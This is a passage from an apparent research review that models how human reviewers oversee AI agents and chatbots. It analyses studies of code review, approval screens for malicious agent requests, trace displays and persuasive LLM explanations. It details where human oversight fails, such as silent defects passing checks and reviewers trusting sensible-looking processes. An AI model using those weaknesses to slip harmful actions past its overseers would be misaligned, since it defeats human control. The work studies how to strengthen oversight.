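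The article is a perspective piece and reports no fitted human data, so this is a prediction. The closest test is in the 2021 air traffic study by Strickland and colleagues. A peer reviewer suggested that participants might read the advice first and move part of the way toward the recommended answer before looking at the aircraft. In a race model, this early shift has the same effect as a lower threshold for that answer. Strickland and colleagues fitted a version that allowed thresholds to change with the advice and found no support for it. The advice seems to have affected the accumulation rates throughout the decision.

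If advice generally works this way, Xu and colleagues have chosen the wrong target, because moving the starting point back to neutral would do little for people who keep accumulating evidence in the direction of the advice. These people would follow wrong advice as often in their slow responses as in their fast ones, as in the invented critique example in the section on fitting.

The test is not decisive, because the air traffic aid was very unlike a chatbot. It showed one word instead of a fluent argument, participants used it for only two sessions, and accepting bad advice cost them money. Xu and colleagues are concerned with people who have long been used to accepting AI answers, and who might develop a starting bias over that time.

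People may start with some bias toward agreeing with advice, but the estimates from the X-ray experiments are a poor guide to its size. Van Maanen and colleagues report a prior preference for agreeing that is between 5 and 30 times as large as the effect of the AI label. In their first experiment, the average distance to the threshold for human advice was 3.05 for agreeing and 4.06 for disagreeing. In the second, the averages were 3.54 and 3.68, which is almost no preference, and when the advice was right, agreeing had the higher threshold. A bias that exists before people see the evidence should not reverse depending on what the evidence turns out to be.

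Friction could still work for other reasons. A devil's advocate that points out a real flaw gives the user information, which should raise the drift rate. Seeing two agents disagree might make people more cautious, and reading both arguments takes time. Any of these could improve accuracy, so better decisions would not show that the starting point had moved. Friction could also do harm, since objections to a sound answer may persuade people to reject it. Xu and colleagues themselves expect that too much friction would overwhelm people, who would then go back to accepting whatever the AI says.

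An experiment could separate these explanations by comparing ordinary advice, the same advice plus a devil's advocate, and the same advice after an equally long delay. If friction works by removing a starting bias, people should follow both wrong and right advice less often, mainly in their fastest responses. If the delay helps as much as the devil's advocate, the arguments add little. If the devil's advocate reduces agreement with wrong advice equally in fast and slow responses, it is probably changing how people weigh the evidence.

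## Reviews that take minutes instead of seconds

The participants in the air traffic experiments decided in about two seconds. Someone checking an AI agent's code may need ten minutes to read the request, search for the relevant lines, run a test, wait for the result and perhaps give up. The standard diffusion model instead assumes that the reviewer accumulates evidence in a single process, at a constant average rate, from the moment the item appears until they respond. If that assumption is false, a fitting program will still return values for drift rate and caution, but they may not measure how fast the reviewer gathers evidence or how cautious they are.

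The meta-analysis *Age differences in diffusion model parameters* lists fast responses as one of the model's four central assumptions, along with continuous accumulation, single-stage decisions and constant parameters. But a slow task is a problem only if it violates one of the other three, and some slow tasks may not.

### What goes wrong in a long review

Reading time is the most obvious problem. The model includes it in non-decision time, which is assumed to be roughly constant, but longer logs take longer to read. The reviewer in the EZ-diffusion example was right about 80% of the answers and had a drift rate of 0.29 and a caution of 4.78. Suppose each item now comes with a passage that takes ten seconds to read on average, with a standard deviation of five seconds because the passages differ in length. The reviewer weighs the evidence exactly as before, but the variance of the response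 times rises from 15.3 to 40.3, and the formulas now give a drift rate of 0.23 and a caution of 6.1. An aid made of long, uneven explanations could therefore seem to make people more cautious and less well informed when it only gave them more to read.

Evidence in a long review also tends to arrive suddenly. A reviewer can read forty harmless lines of code and then see the one that reveals the flaw. Until then, the only evidence is that the reviewer hasn't found anything. If an item starts with a 50% chance of being flawed, and the reviewer would find a flaw at a rate of one per ten minutes, the chance that the item is flawed drops to 27% after ten minutes without finding one and to 12% after twenty. So reviewers reject an item after a sudden discovery, but approval depends mostly on when they stop looking.

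A stopping habit like this can look like good information in the diffusion model. For example, two reviewers might each approve 95% of sound items after ten minutes on average. The first always stops at about the same point, so the standard deviation of their times is one minute, while the second's is three minutes. Applied to the sound items, the EZ formulas give the first reviewer a drift rate 73% higher, because less variable times at the same accuracy imply a faster build-up of evidence. But the first reviewer may simply be stopping after about ten minutes each time.

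Caution may also fall during a review, as people get bored or a deadline approaches. Boag and colleagues point out that response times then lose some of the long slow tail that the standard model predicts. Falling caution makes slow decisions less accurate, but so does a mixture of easy and hard items, so an analyst can't infer falling caution from slow errors alone. Falling caution can also distort a comparison between aids. If reviewers demand less evidence after ten minutes, an aid that helps them finish sooner will seem to raise their caution, because they make more of their decisions before the drop.

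In some reviews, people skim instead of checking. Suppose they skim 60% of items, taking half a minute and getting 55% right, and check the other 40% properly, taking six minutes and getting 90% right. An aid that raises the share of proper checks to 60% would increase average accuracy from 69% to 76% and average time from 2.7 minutes to 3.8. Fitting a model to the pooled data would probably make this look like greater caution within each review. But people would just be checking properly more often, while needing no more evidence in each proper check than before.

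Interruptions, like the phone call in the EZ-diffusion example, also inflate the variance. In a long review, some interruptions come from the work itself, such as waiting forty seconds for a test suite to run.

Even if every assumption held, reviews this long would yield little data. At eight minutes per review, the 200 trials that Boag and colleagues recommend for each condition would take one person almost 27 hours.

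### Evidence that the model works for slower tasks

The best evidence for the model comes from tasks that take a few seconds. In *Diffusion Modeling and Intelligence*, Lerche, von Krause and colleagues (2020) gave 125 people nine slow tasks and nine fast ones, and reviewed two earlier studies of slow tasks.

| Task | Mean response time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is meaningful | 2.2 s | The model fitted very well |
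| Nine slow tasks, including mazes, equations and grammar | 2.5 to 4.3 s | The model fitted as well as it did for nine fast tasks |
| Comparing the total areas of two sets of rectangles | About 7 s | The four main parameters responded to experimental changes much as in fast tasks |

The seven-second task, which Veronika Lerche and Andreas Voss reported in 2019, is the most relevant to oversight because they tried to change one parameter at a time. They varied the difficulty to change the drift rate, asked for speed or accuracy to change caution, required a more complicated movement to lengthen non-decision time, and made one answer more profitable to shift the starting point. The results resembled those from fast tasks. This eases the concern about longer tasks, but the earlier doubts about what speed and accuracy instructions change still apply.

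In the 2020 study, each person did 100 trials of every task. Lerche and colleagues tested the fit by simulating data from the fitted models and setting a cutoff that 1% of the simulated data sets would fail. On average, 1.1% of the real data sets failed it, for slow and fast tasks alike. A factor shared by the drift rates in the slow tasks correlated at 0.68 with general intelligence, so these drift rates presumably measure a real ability. However, a modest misfit can go undetected with only 100 responses per task, and a good fit does not prove that people accumulated evidence continuously.

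Lerche and colleagues also argue that a task with several steps can suit the model. In the rectangle task, people typically compared one red and one blue rectangle, remembered the difference, and moved on to the next pair. Each comparison may have its own drift rate, but over many comparisons these rates average out and the total moves at a roughly steady pace. This argument seems right for reviews that draw on many small, similar pieces of evidence, such as judging the overall quality of an essay, but it does not apply to reviewing a program with one wrong line.

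An experiment on sudden jumps in evidence fits this reading. In *Sequential sampling models with variable boundaries and non-normal noise* (Voss, Lerche and colleagues, 2019), 81 people classified a single character as a letter or a number, or decided whether letters or numbers were in the majority among 16 moving characters. With a single character, which took people about half a second, a model that allowed jumps fitted clearly better than the standard one. With 16 characters, correct decisions took 1.1 seconds under speed instructions and 1.8 seconds under accuracy instructions. The evidence moved more smoothly in this slower task, which brought it closer to the standard model, probably because people had to combine many small pieces of information.

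Voss and colleagues also found little sign that people's thresholds collapsed as time passed. A model with a partial change early in the decision fit somewhat better, but some people lowered their thresholds and others raised them. These results don't show what happens after ten minutes, when people may be bored.

More recent evidence is less favourable. *When does the drift diffusion model fail in risky choice?* (Hellmann and Pachur, 2026) combined 14 data sets in which 1,388 people made choices about gambles. The diffusion model described response times rather poorly when people accepted or rejected a gamble, and satisfactorily when they chose between two complex ones. Its estimates of people's preferences still agreed fairly well with those from a model that ignored response times. So the diffusion model can produce plausible parameter values without explaining the response times. Approving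 an agent's request is also an accept-or-reject choice, although judging errors differs from having preferences among gambles.

The model has therefore worked for tasks of up to about seven seconds under controlled conditions. An eight-minute review is nearly seventy times as long. For reviews like that, a researcher has to change the task, collect more data than the choice and response time, or use another model.

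### Splitting the review into short judgements

The simplest remedy is to turn one long review into many short ones. To study an aid for code review, a researcher could:

1. list the requirements that the code has to meet;
2. show one requirement and the few lines that implement it, and ask whether the lines are correct;
3. fit the diffusion model to these judgements, with and without the aid;
4. have other reviewers check whole programs, to see whether an aid that raises the drift rate in the short task also helps in the long one.

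The last step matters because, in the short task, the researcher has already chosen the requirement and found the relevant lines, which may be the hardest part of a real review. Small errors also add up over a whole program. If reviewers wrongly reject 5% of sound pieces and their errors are independent, they will raise at least one false alarm on 40% of sound programs with ten pieces.

### Recording clicks, lookups and gaze

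Another approach keeps the review whole and records what people do during it. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023), 126 people steered a ship on a screen and watched how six other ships reacted, to find the one that was hunting or shadowing them. They could move as many times as they liked before answering, and each move gave them a little more evidence, so the number of moves roughly measured how much evidence they wanted. An automated aid that highlighted the most suspicious ship made them faster and more accurate, but a sentence giving the reason for the highlight had little effect.

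Counting moves is better than timing the whole trial, because a pause for thought then doesn't count as gathering evidence. If people make fewer moves with the aid, they may have become less cautious, or the aid may have made each move more informative, so that they reach the same standard of evidence in fewer moves. An analyst needs accuracy to tell these two explanations apart, just as with response times.

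*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a study of people overseeing a coding agent, shows how much more such records can reveal. The study gave 36 people six short Python tasks each. The agent wrote the code, and participants could read it, edit it, run it on their own examples or question the agent before handing it over. Two tasks had correct code, two had code with an error that made the supplied checks fail, and two had code with a silent defect that the checks missed. Participants were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality. Smart glasses recorded participants' gaze, a watch recorded physiological signals, and the software logged typing, cursor movements, test runs and messages to the agent.

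Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects that had usable results. They were confident whether or not they fixed the defect. On 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Dissanayake and colleagues coded the messages and tests, which let them see how far each review got.

| Stage | Reviews that reached it | Share of those at the previous stage |
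|---|---|---|
| All reviews of silent defects | 71 | |
| Tested a risk connected with the requirements | 40 | 56% |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 | 88% |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 86% |
| Fixed it | 26 | 87% |

The other two fixes came from reviews that did not follow this path. In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal it.

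Of the 43 reviews that left the defect in place, 29 failed at the first stage, where people had to decide what to test. If an aid made everyone who saw revealing evidence recognise the defect, and the last step stayed as it was, the number of fixes by this route would rise from 26 to about 30. If an aid instead got everyone to test a relevant risk, and the later steps stayed the same, the number would rise to about 46. The estimate of 46 is optimistic, since people who need prompting may also be worse at the later steps. Still, the comparison suggests that a list of untested requirements would help more than a clearer display of test results. We would miss these first-stage failures if we used only short judgements, which mostly measure recognition, and people did fairly well at that here.

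How much participants did during a review was much less informative than what they did. They went beyond the supplied checks in 92% of reviews of silent defects in the first round of three tasks and 91% in the second. But they recognised 31% of the defects in the first round and 54% in the second, after they had seen their earlier results. In reviews that fixed the defect, participants spent 62% of the time not typing, compared with 43% in the other reviews. They were probably reading and thinking during much of that time, so excluding pauses as idle time would probably have removed useful parts of the review.

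Gaze did not consistently distinguish reviews that fixed the defect from reviews that missed it. Across all reviews, people's eyes paused on fewer points per minute when they fixed the defect. But the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other paused on more points per minute when they fixed the defect. The physiological signals did not distinguish the outcomes either. The gaze measures covered general eye movement. A researcher testing an aid would learn more from measuring whether reviewers looked at the faulty line, and for how long.

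The study's data also appear to violate the assumption that reviews of the same kind are repeated measurements of one process. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the effect is uncertain. If it is real, experiments on long reviews need to balance the order of items especially carefully.

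This kind of analysis is laborious. Two coders independently classified a quarter of the messages and agreed on 75% of them. The analysis also produces a success rate for each stage rather than a drift rate, although a researcher could fit a diffusion model to one stage, such as deciding whether a test result reveals a defect.

### Letting the item and the aid start at different times

When a reviewer reads an answer and then a critique, the critique can't affect the decision until they reach it. A model with separate onset times allows for this. One source of evidence drives the running total at first, and the second joins in later:

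drift before the second source starts = weight₁ × source₁

drift afterwards = weight₁ × source₁ + weight₂ × source₂

The fitting program estimates the two weights and the gap between the onsets. Without the gap, the estimates can't distinguish weak evidence from late evidence. In the critique experiment, the verdict shifted the drift rate by 0.19. If reviewers don't read the verdict until two seconds into a five-second decision, its average effect over that decision is 0.11. A researcher comparing two screen layouts might then conclude that one layout makes the critique less persuasive, when reviewers just notice it later.

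Chen, Lombardi and colleagues (2022), in *Older adults process the probability of winning sooner but weigh it less*, used such a model to measure the effects of a display aid. Younger and older adults accepted or rejected gambles, and on some trials a colour code made the probabilities stand out. In the fitted model, the colours gave probability more weight in both age groups. They did not clearly change caution or when probability entered the decision relative to the amount of money, although Chen and colleagues had predicted that probability would enter sooner. The estimated change in relative timing was −0.02 seconds, with a plausible range from −0.30 to 0.26, so a modest shift in either direction remains possible.

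The aid therefore seems to have worked by making people use the information more, which average choices and times could not have shown. But the task was to accept or reject gambles, and Hellmann and Pachur found that the ordinary diffusion model fits such choices poorly. Separate onset times may solve part of that problem, since they call for models that include how people acquire information. In oversight, the method suits reviews that last several seconds and have two or three sources on the screen. In a ten-minute review, people go back and forth between sources, so a single onset time for each would describe very little of the process. Gaze or click records can then show which source a reviewer was using at each moment.

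### Stopping reviewers at set times

The researcher can also take caution out of the comparison by deciding when each review ends. Reviewers start reading, a signal tells them to answer immediately, and the signal comes at a different time in each review. Plotting sensitivity (d') against the stopping time shows how quickly useful information accumulates, without any assumption about thresholds. The usual curve is

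d'(t) = D × [1 − exp(−(t − δ)/τ)], for t greater than δ

D is the sensitivity that reviewers would approach with unlimited time, δ is the time before they learn anything useful, and τ sets how long sensitivity takes to rise after that. Unlike the square-root rule, this curve levels off, which is more realistic for someone who has read everything they can understand. An aid can change any of the three. In this invented example, a highlighter cuts τ from four minutes to two, while an explanation raises D from 1.5 to 2.5 but takes an extra minute to read.

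| Stopping time | No aid | Highlighter | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0 |
| 4 minutes | 0.79 | 1.17 | 0.98 |
| 8 minutes | 1.24 | 1.45 | 1.94 |
| 16 minutes | 1.46 | 1.50 | 2.42 |

The highlighter would do better in an experiment with a four-minute limit, while the explanation would do better with an eight-minute limit. An organisation that gives its reviewers four minutes should probably choose the highlighter, but it may want to use the explanation and allow more time for its most dangerous cases.

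The signal has to come at an unpredictable time, because people who know they have only two minutes will skim from the start. The two-minute and sixteen-minute data points would then come from different ways of reading. Listening for a signal also takes some attention, which may lower performance a little in every condition.

The main drawback is the reviewing time required. Testing four stopping times with and without one aid makes eight conditions. With 50 flawed and 50 sound items in each, the study needs 800 reviews, or about 100 hours of reviewing, and a d' near 1 in any one condition would still have a standard error of about 0.26. Asking the same reviewer for a provisional answer every few minutes would take less time, but people who have committed to an answer may look for reasons to keep it.

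### The rate of finding flaws

For a review that amounts to a hunt for one hidden flaw, the natural quantity is the chance of finding it in the next minute. Medical statisticians analyse the time until a patient relapses in the same way, and call this chance a hazard. If it has a constant value h, then

P(found within t minutes) = 1 − exp(−ht)

The analyst estimates h by dividing the number of flaws found by the total minutes spent searching, including the minutes in reviews that found nothing. A reviewer who gives up after six minutes has shown only that finding the flaw would have taken more than six minutes.

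If reviewers give up at a rate q, the share of flaws they find is h/(h + q), and the average review takes 1/(h + q) minutes. Both rates can be roughly estimated from the averages that Dissanayake and colleagues report. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on each silent-defect task they resolved and 5.8 on each of the others, for a total of about 552 minutes across 28 successes and 43 failures. Dividing each count by the total time gives an h of about 0.05 per minute and a q of about 0.08. The next table starts from these values and adds two imaginary aids.

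| | Finding rate, h | Giving-up rate, q | Flaws found | Average review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 0.05 | 0.08 | 38% | 7.7 min |
| Aid that makes flaws easier to find | 0.10 | 0.08 | 56% | 5.6 min |
| Aid that makes people keep looking | 0.05 | 0.04 | 56% | 11.1 min |

In these reviews, h corresponds to drift rate and q corresponds roughly to the inverse of caution. Reviewers found the same share of flaws with either aid, so only the review times show which aid gave them better information.

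The conversion is crude because time on task includes not only searching but also writing prompts, waiting for the agent and, in successful reviews, fixing the defect and testing the fix. The true finding rate must therefore be higher. The five-minute difference between resolved and unresolved tasks also does not prove that people found defects by looking for longer. With constant rates, reviews that end in a discovery take as long on average as reviews that end in giving up, so repair time could account for some or all of the difference. A study designed for this analysis should ask reviewers to press a key as soon as they notice a flaw.

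The finding rate may also seem to fall during a review even if nobody is getting tired. Suppose reviewers find half the flaws at a rate of 0.2 a minute and the other half at 0.02. The average rate is 0.11 at first, but after ten minutes reviewers have found most of the easy flaws, and the average for the rest is 0.05. Real defects can differ this much. In the coding study, the share of defects that participants resolved ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. The analyst should therefore give each flaw its own rate, or compare the aids on the same flaws.

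The model also needs a rate at which reviewers report nonexistent flaws in sound items. If an aid doubles both this false report rate and the rate of finding real flaws, it may only have made reviewers more willing to report flaws.

### Joint models from educational testing

Exams have the same shape as many oversight studies, with few long items per person, large differences in difficulty and some people who don't try. Test researchers deal with this by modelling answers and times together for everyone at once, with separate terms for the person and the item. A simple version, with a term added for an aid, is

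log odds of a correct decision = reviewer's skill − item's difficulty + aid's effect on accuracy

log of review time = item's length − reviewer's speed + aid's effect on time + noise

If the aid's effect on log time is −0.22, reviews are 20% shorter with it, whether the item usually takes two minutes or twenty. Ten reviews per person are far too few to fit a separate diffusion model to each reviewer, but sixty reviewers would produce 600 reviews, enough for a useful estimate of the aid's average effects. The log-time model doesn't depend on assumptions about how people reach a decision, so it can be used for long reviews. For the same reason, it can't show whether an aid that makes people slower and more accurate gave them better information or made them more patient.

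Other versions keep the diffusion model but make the drift rate depend on both the person and the item. In the Q-diffusion model, which Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2011, the drift rate is the person's ability divided by the item's difficulty. Researchers have fitted it to chess and spelling tests. *Test-Taking Motivation in Education Students* used a related model for cognitive ability tasks and mock exam questions. For the exam questions, the two boundaries stood for correct and incorrect responses.

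Dividing ability by difficulty always gives a positive drift rate, so the model predicts that even the weakest reviewer does better than chance on the hardest item. But reviewers often do much worse than chance on a well-hidden flaw, as with the defect that only 8% of participants resolved. Subtracting difficulty from ability is safer because it allows negative drift rates. These models also bring back the assumption that evidence accumulates continuously, so they suit short test questions better than long reviews.

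### Matching the method to the review

The right method depends mostly on how evidence reaches the reviewer, and a review's length is only a rough guide to that. The recommendations for reviews that take minutes are proposals, because the methods come from other fields and have been used little or not at all in oversight experiments.

| Type of review | Method | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no check that takes up to about ten seconds | Standard diffusion or race model | Choice, time, and whether the aid was right |
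| A check of several seconds in which people read the item and the aid in turn | Diffusion model with separate onset times | The same, and where people look first |
| A long output that divides into separate claims | Short judgements, with some whole reviews for comparison | Choice and time for each claim |
| An argument or debate that the reviewer understands gradually | Random stopping times | Answer at each stopping time |
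| Code or an agent's log with one hidden flaw | Rates of finding flaws and giving up | Moment of discovery, minutes of searching and false reports |
| Work that requires planning a test, running it and interpreting the result | Success rate at each stage | Tests, messages, edits and lookups |
| A few long items for each of many reviewers | Joint model of accuracy and time | Choice and time, with the same items seen by many people |

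## Reading existing oversight experiments through the model

Researchers have published accuracy and review times for many oversight aids, usually without fitting a response time model. Their averages are enough to calculate rough drift rates and caution values. These estimates are mostly useful for ruling out some explanations of reviewers' behavior and for identifying which missing measurement we would need to choose between the rest.

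### Four approval screens

The study behind the example of the invoice file suits this best. Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and asked each to approve or deny 12 requests from an agent, half of them malicious. Each person used one of four screens, which gives 240 decisions per screen:

- a prompt with a short description of the action;
- the same prompt with the exact details, such as which file would go to whom;
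- a chronological log of the agent's earlier steps, with the user's original instruction;
- a summary, which contained the same facts as the log but arranged them around one statement of what the action would do.

For the invoice file, reviewers read a statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would now go to the auditor. They still had to decide whether this broke the user's instruction. The log and summary screens contain the same facts, so comparing them tests the effect of how those facts are organised.

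In the table, a hit is a malicious request that the reviewer denied.

| Screen | Malicious requests denied | Safe requests denied | Accuracy | d' | c | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 54 of 120 | 10 of 120 | 68% | 1.26 | 0.75 | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 68 of 120 | 12 of 120 | 73% | 1.45 | 0.56 | 23.4 s |
| Log | 81 of 120 | 15 of 120 | 78% | 1.60 | 0.35 | 38.6 s |
| Summary | 91 of 120 | 17 of 120 | 81% | 1.77 | 0.19 | 33.2 s |

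From the prompt to the summary, d' rises by 0.52 and c falls by 0.57. If every decision were independent, the standard errors of these changes would be about 0.28 and 0.14. Between the log and the summary, d' rises by only 0.17, with a standard error of about 0.27. The true errors are probably larger, since each person made 12 decisions. So the study is fairly good evidence that fuller screens made people less inclined to approve, and weaker evidence that they helped people tell malicious requests from safe ones. Benk and Miller's experiment also found a clearer change in the criterion than in sensitivity.

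### Rough drift rates for the approval screens

The formula for the time needed to reach a fixed accuracy can be turned round to give the drift rate:

v = √[L(2P − 1) / 2T] and a = L / v

P is the accuracy, L is its log odds and T is the mean decision time. For the log, P is 0.775, L is 1.24 and T is 38.6 seconds, so v is 0.094 and a is 13.2. The first row of the next table gives the results for three of the screens, and the other rows give them under different assumptions.

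| Assumptions | v, prompt | v, log | v, summary | a, prompt | a, log | a, summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias, no reading time | 0.093 | 0.094 | 0.116 | 8.3 | 13.2 | 12.4 |
| Starting bias, no reading time | 0.111 | 0.098 | 0.117 | 9.9 | 13.7 | 12.6 |
| No bias, reading time of 5, 25 and 15 s | 0.112 | 0.158 | 0.156 | 6.9 | 7.8 | 9.2 |
| Starting bias and the same reading times | 0.134 | 0.165 | 0.158 | 8.2 | 8.1 | 9.3 |

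In the first row, the log made people demand about 60% more evidence than the bare prompt did, but it did not help them gather it faster. The summary raised the drift rate by 23% over the log and slightly lowered caution. An organisation that trusted these results would build the summary instead of the log.

The third row, which assumes that people spent 5 seconds just reading the prompt, 25 seconds reading the log and 15 seconds reading the summary, supports a different decision. These reading times are invented but not absurd. The log's drift rate is now 42% higher than the prompt's, and adding the summary to the log only makes people somewhat more cautious. If the model includes a starting bias, the prompt's drift rate is higher than the log's before the reading times are subtracted and lower afterwards.

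Using medians instead of means matters less. In the diffusion model, mean decision times are about 30% longer than medians at these accuracies. Correcting for this would lower every drift rate in the first row by about an eighth without changing their order. But the correction assumes that times were equally skewed on every screen, and a few people who read the whole log line by line would raise the log screen's mean time without changing its median.

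The malicious requests themselves give another reason to doubt the first row. Many looked harmless on their own and broke the user's instruction only in combination with earlier steps. The prompt did not show those steps, so being more cautious could not have revealed the problem. On these requests, the log must have supplied information that people could use. Scores on comprehension questions, which rose from 57% with the prompt to 77% with the log and 82% with the summary, are also consistent with this. A single drift rate per screen averages over requests where the prompt was adequate and requests where it was useless.

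### A higher standard for approval

The assumption of no bias is plainly wrong for the prompt. People approved 73% of requests with it, although exactly half were safe. If this lean was a starting bias, the shares of malicious requests denied (H) and safe requests denied (F) give the evidence that people required for each answer:

evidence needed to deny: 2v(a − z) = ln(H / F)

evidence needed to approve: 2vz = ln[(1 − F) / (1 − H)]

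People denied about 5.4 malicious requests for every safe one they denied, whether the screen showed the prompt, the log or the summary. For every malicious request they approved, they approved 1.7 safe ones with the prompt, 2.7 with the log and 3.6 with the summary. On this account, the fuller screens raised the standard for approving a request but did not change the standard for denying one.

The account predicts that, with the prompt, approvals should take about 12 seconds on average and denials about 28. If the start is neutral and there is no drift bias, both should take 16 seconds. If there is a drift bias, the times should depend on the type of request instead. Hossain and colleagues timed the decisions, so they could test these predictions without recruiting new participants.

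### How uncertain the approval results are

Chance alone could explain much of the difference between the log and the summary. Even if all the assumptions in the first row were right, the standard errors of the two drift rates would be at least 0.010 and 0.011, so the gap of 0.022 is about 1.4 standard errors.

The published intervals are also wide. After adjustment for task type, workflow length and trial order, people approved malicious requests 7.9 percentage points less often with the summary than with the log, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points less often to 3.8 points more often. They approved safe requests 1.7 points less often (from 10.9 less to 7.5 more). The summary saved 5.4 seconds, with an interval from 0.1 to 11.0 that treats the set of requests as fixed. Hossain and colleagues did not preregister these analyses and describe them as exploratory.

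The following data would do most to settle what the screens changed:

- the time of each decision, split by type of request and by response, to identify the kind of bias;
- times from a block in which people only read the screen and press a key, to estimate reading time;
- results for all four screens on requests that were harmful in themselves and on those that were harmful only in context;
- more decisions per person on at least two screens, so that differences between groups of 20 people do not pass for differences between screens;
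- some summaries that are wrong.

Hossain and colleagues themselves propose the last of these. Every summary in the study was correct, so we cannot tell from the results whether people checked the statement or simply believed it.

### Faster error finding in agent traces

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a new display for a web-browsing agent's trace, the record of its steps and screenshots. The display listed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. It marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, with a link to the relevant part of the trace. Twelve employees of a large technology firm each checked four answers with the ordinary trace and four with the new display. Half the answers were wrong, and a timer turned red after five minutes.

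People judged 35 of 48 answers correctly with the ordinary trace and 37 of 48 with the new display. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers in both conditions, so the difference comes from two correct answers that people rejected with the ordinary trace. With the usual correction for small counts, those two answers would raise d' from 1.38 to 2.15, so d' is unreliable with so few trials.

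| | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time when people caught an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Mean time when people missed an error | 252 s | 234 s |
| Mean time when people accepted a sound answer | 208 s | 211 s |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The links made people faster on wrong answers but not on sound ones. A higher drift rate on wrong answers fits this better than a shorter non-decision time, perhaps because a requirement marked as contradicted is easy to notice. People would also have had to lower their caution, or they would have caught more errors. A shorter non-decision time is the more natural explanation, since the links could have saved people from searching through the trace, but it should have made them faster on sound answers too.

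The rise in confidence suggests a drift bias toward accepting the answer. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect the green check marks caused it, since the display marked a requirement as met whenever the agent's own trace recorded it as met. A drift bias should also have made people miss more errors. They missed 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display, but the standard error of the difference is about 14 percentage points, so the experiment could have failed to detect a moderate increase. People also tend to feel surer of answers they reach quickly, so the confidence might be a result of the speed.

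The time limit complicates all of these explanations. People took 271 seconds on average to catch an error with the ordinary trace, shortly before the timer turned red, so some probably decided when they did because time was running out. The uncertainty is also large. The interval for the effect on how quickly people found errors includes no effect, and the interval for the effect on their confidence when they missed errors only just excludes it.

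People's stated reasons are more informative here than their response times. In an earlier think-aloud study by the same team, participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. Participants caught 39% of errors with a flowchart of the process and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions, although the tasks differed between the two designs. If reviewers treat a sensible-looking process as evidence that the answer is right, each additional sensible step moves them closer to accepting the answer.

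### Persuasive explanations

A drift bias toward the AI's answer also seems the most likely cause of the results in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026). In this experiment, 320 people judged whether a person earned more than a certain amount or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. Some also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. After some practice, each person judged 20 cases and got feedback on every one.

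The explanations had no detectable effect on accuracy, but they made people follow the predictions more often, most clearly when the style was neutral. In an exploratory analysis, this increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones.

In the formula for critiques, this looks like a stronger pull toward the verdict, p, without any gain in checking, g. A larger increase in how often people follow wrong predictions would not prove that checking got worse, because percentages have less room to rise near 100%. Suppose people follow 90% of right predictions and 60% of wrong ones. A pull that adds 0.5 to the log odds of each raises these shares to 94% and 71%.

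The timing of the trials makes it impossible to rule out a starting bias. The explanation appeared word by word, and the clock started only when the last word was on the screen. By then people had read the prediction and the argument for it, and may have made up their minds. If the explanation had biased their reading during those seconds, the total would already have shifted when the clock started, and this would appear as a starting bias in a fitted model. When people saw only the prediction, the clock started immediately, so response times with and without the explanation are not comparable.

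Greater caution could also produce the pattern. If the evidence moves people toward the prediction on average, even when the prediction is wrong, people who accumulate more evidence before responding will follow wrong predictions more often. People who read the extremely persuasive explanations took the longest to respond, which fits this explanation, but they may have been stopping to object to the exaggerated language.

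The experiment had more trials than most oversight studies. Each person saw about six wrong predictions and 80 people used each display, which gives almost 500 trials with a wrong prediction per display. That could have supported an estimate for the group if timing had started when the prediction appeared.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect with a cue that carried no information. In the experiment, 240 people judged used-car prices with advice from an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications. Some of them could see what the AI had concluded from each source separately. The advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two conclusions agreed. People still followed it more when they saw agreement, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and seeing disagreement did not change their decisions. Seeing agreement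 therefore pulled people toward the verdict, but they were not obviously making a mistake, because treating agreement as a good sign is reasonable in general.

### Confirmation bias in scalable oversight

Most of these studies asked for a single answer at the end. Recchia and colleagues asked people for probabilities before and after they used the aid, which is closer to the data needed for the model. In the diffusion model, the log odds of an answer rise and fall with the running total of evidence, so each probability is a rough estimate of that total when the person gave it.

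In their first study, 192 people answered four questions each on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban, and spent about seven minutes per question. After talking to the model, they raised the log odds of its original answer by 1.51 when that answer was right and by 0.80 when it was wrong. Half the sum gives the pull toward the model's answer, about 1.15. Half the difference gives the gain from telling right answers from wrong ones, about 0.36. So roughly three-quarters of the increase on right answers came from following the model.

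This is less damning than it sounds, because on average participants gave the model's answers about the weight they deserved. Someone who knew only that the model was right 75% of the time should add ln 3, or 1.10, to the log odds of whatever it answered, and participants knew it was right most of the time. The measure of checking is also imprecise, because the model argued for the right answer in 20 of the 72 conversations where people reached that answer even though the model's original answer was wrong.

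The people who first read arguments for both answers moved toward the model's answer by 1.07, compared with 1.60 for the rest. The gap between right and wrong model answers did not differ detectably between the two groups, so the arguments seem to have weakened the pull toward the model's answer without much changing people's checking. That would explain why the arguments helped when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. The people who read them also gave less accurate final probabilities (a Brier score of 0.376 against 0.329, where lower is better), because they gave less weight to a model that was usually right.

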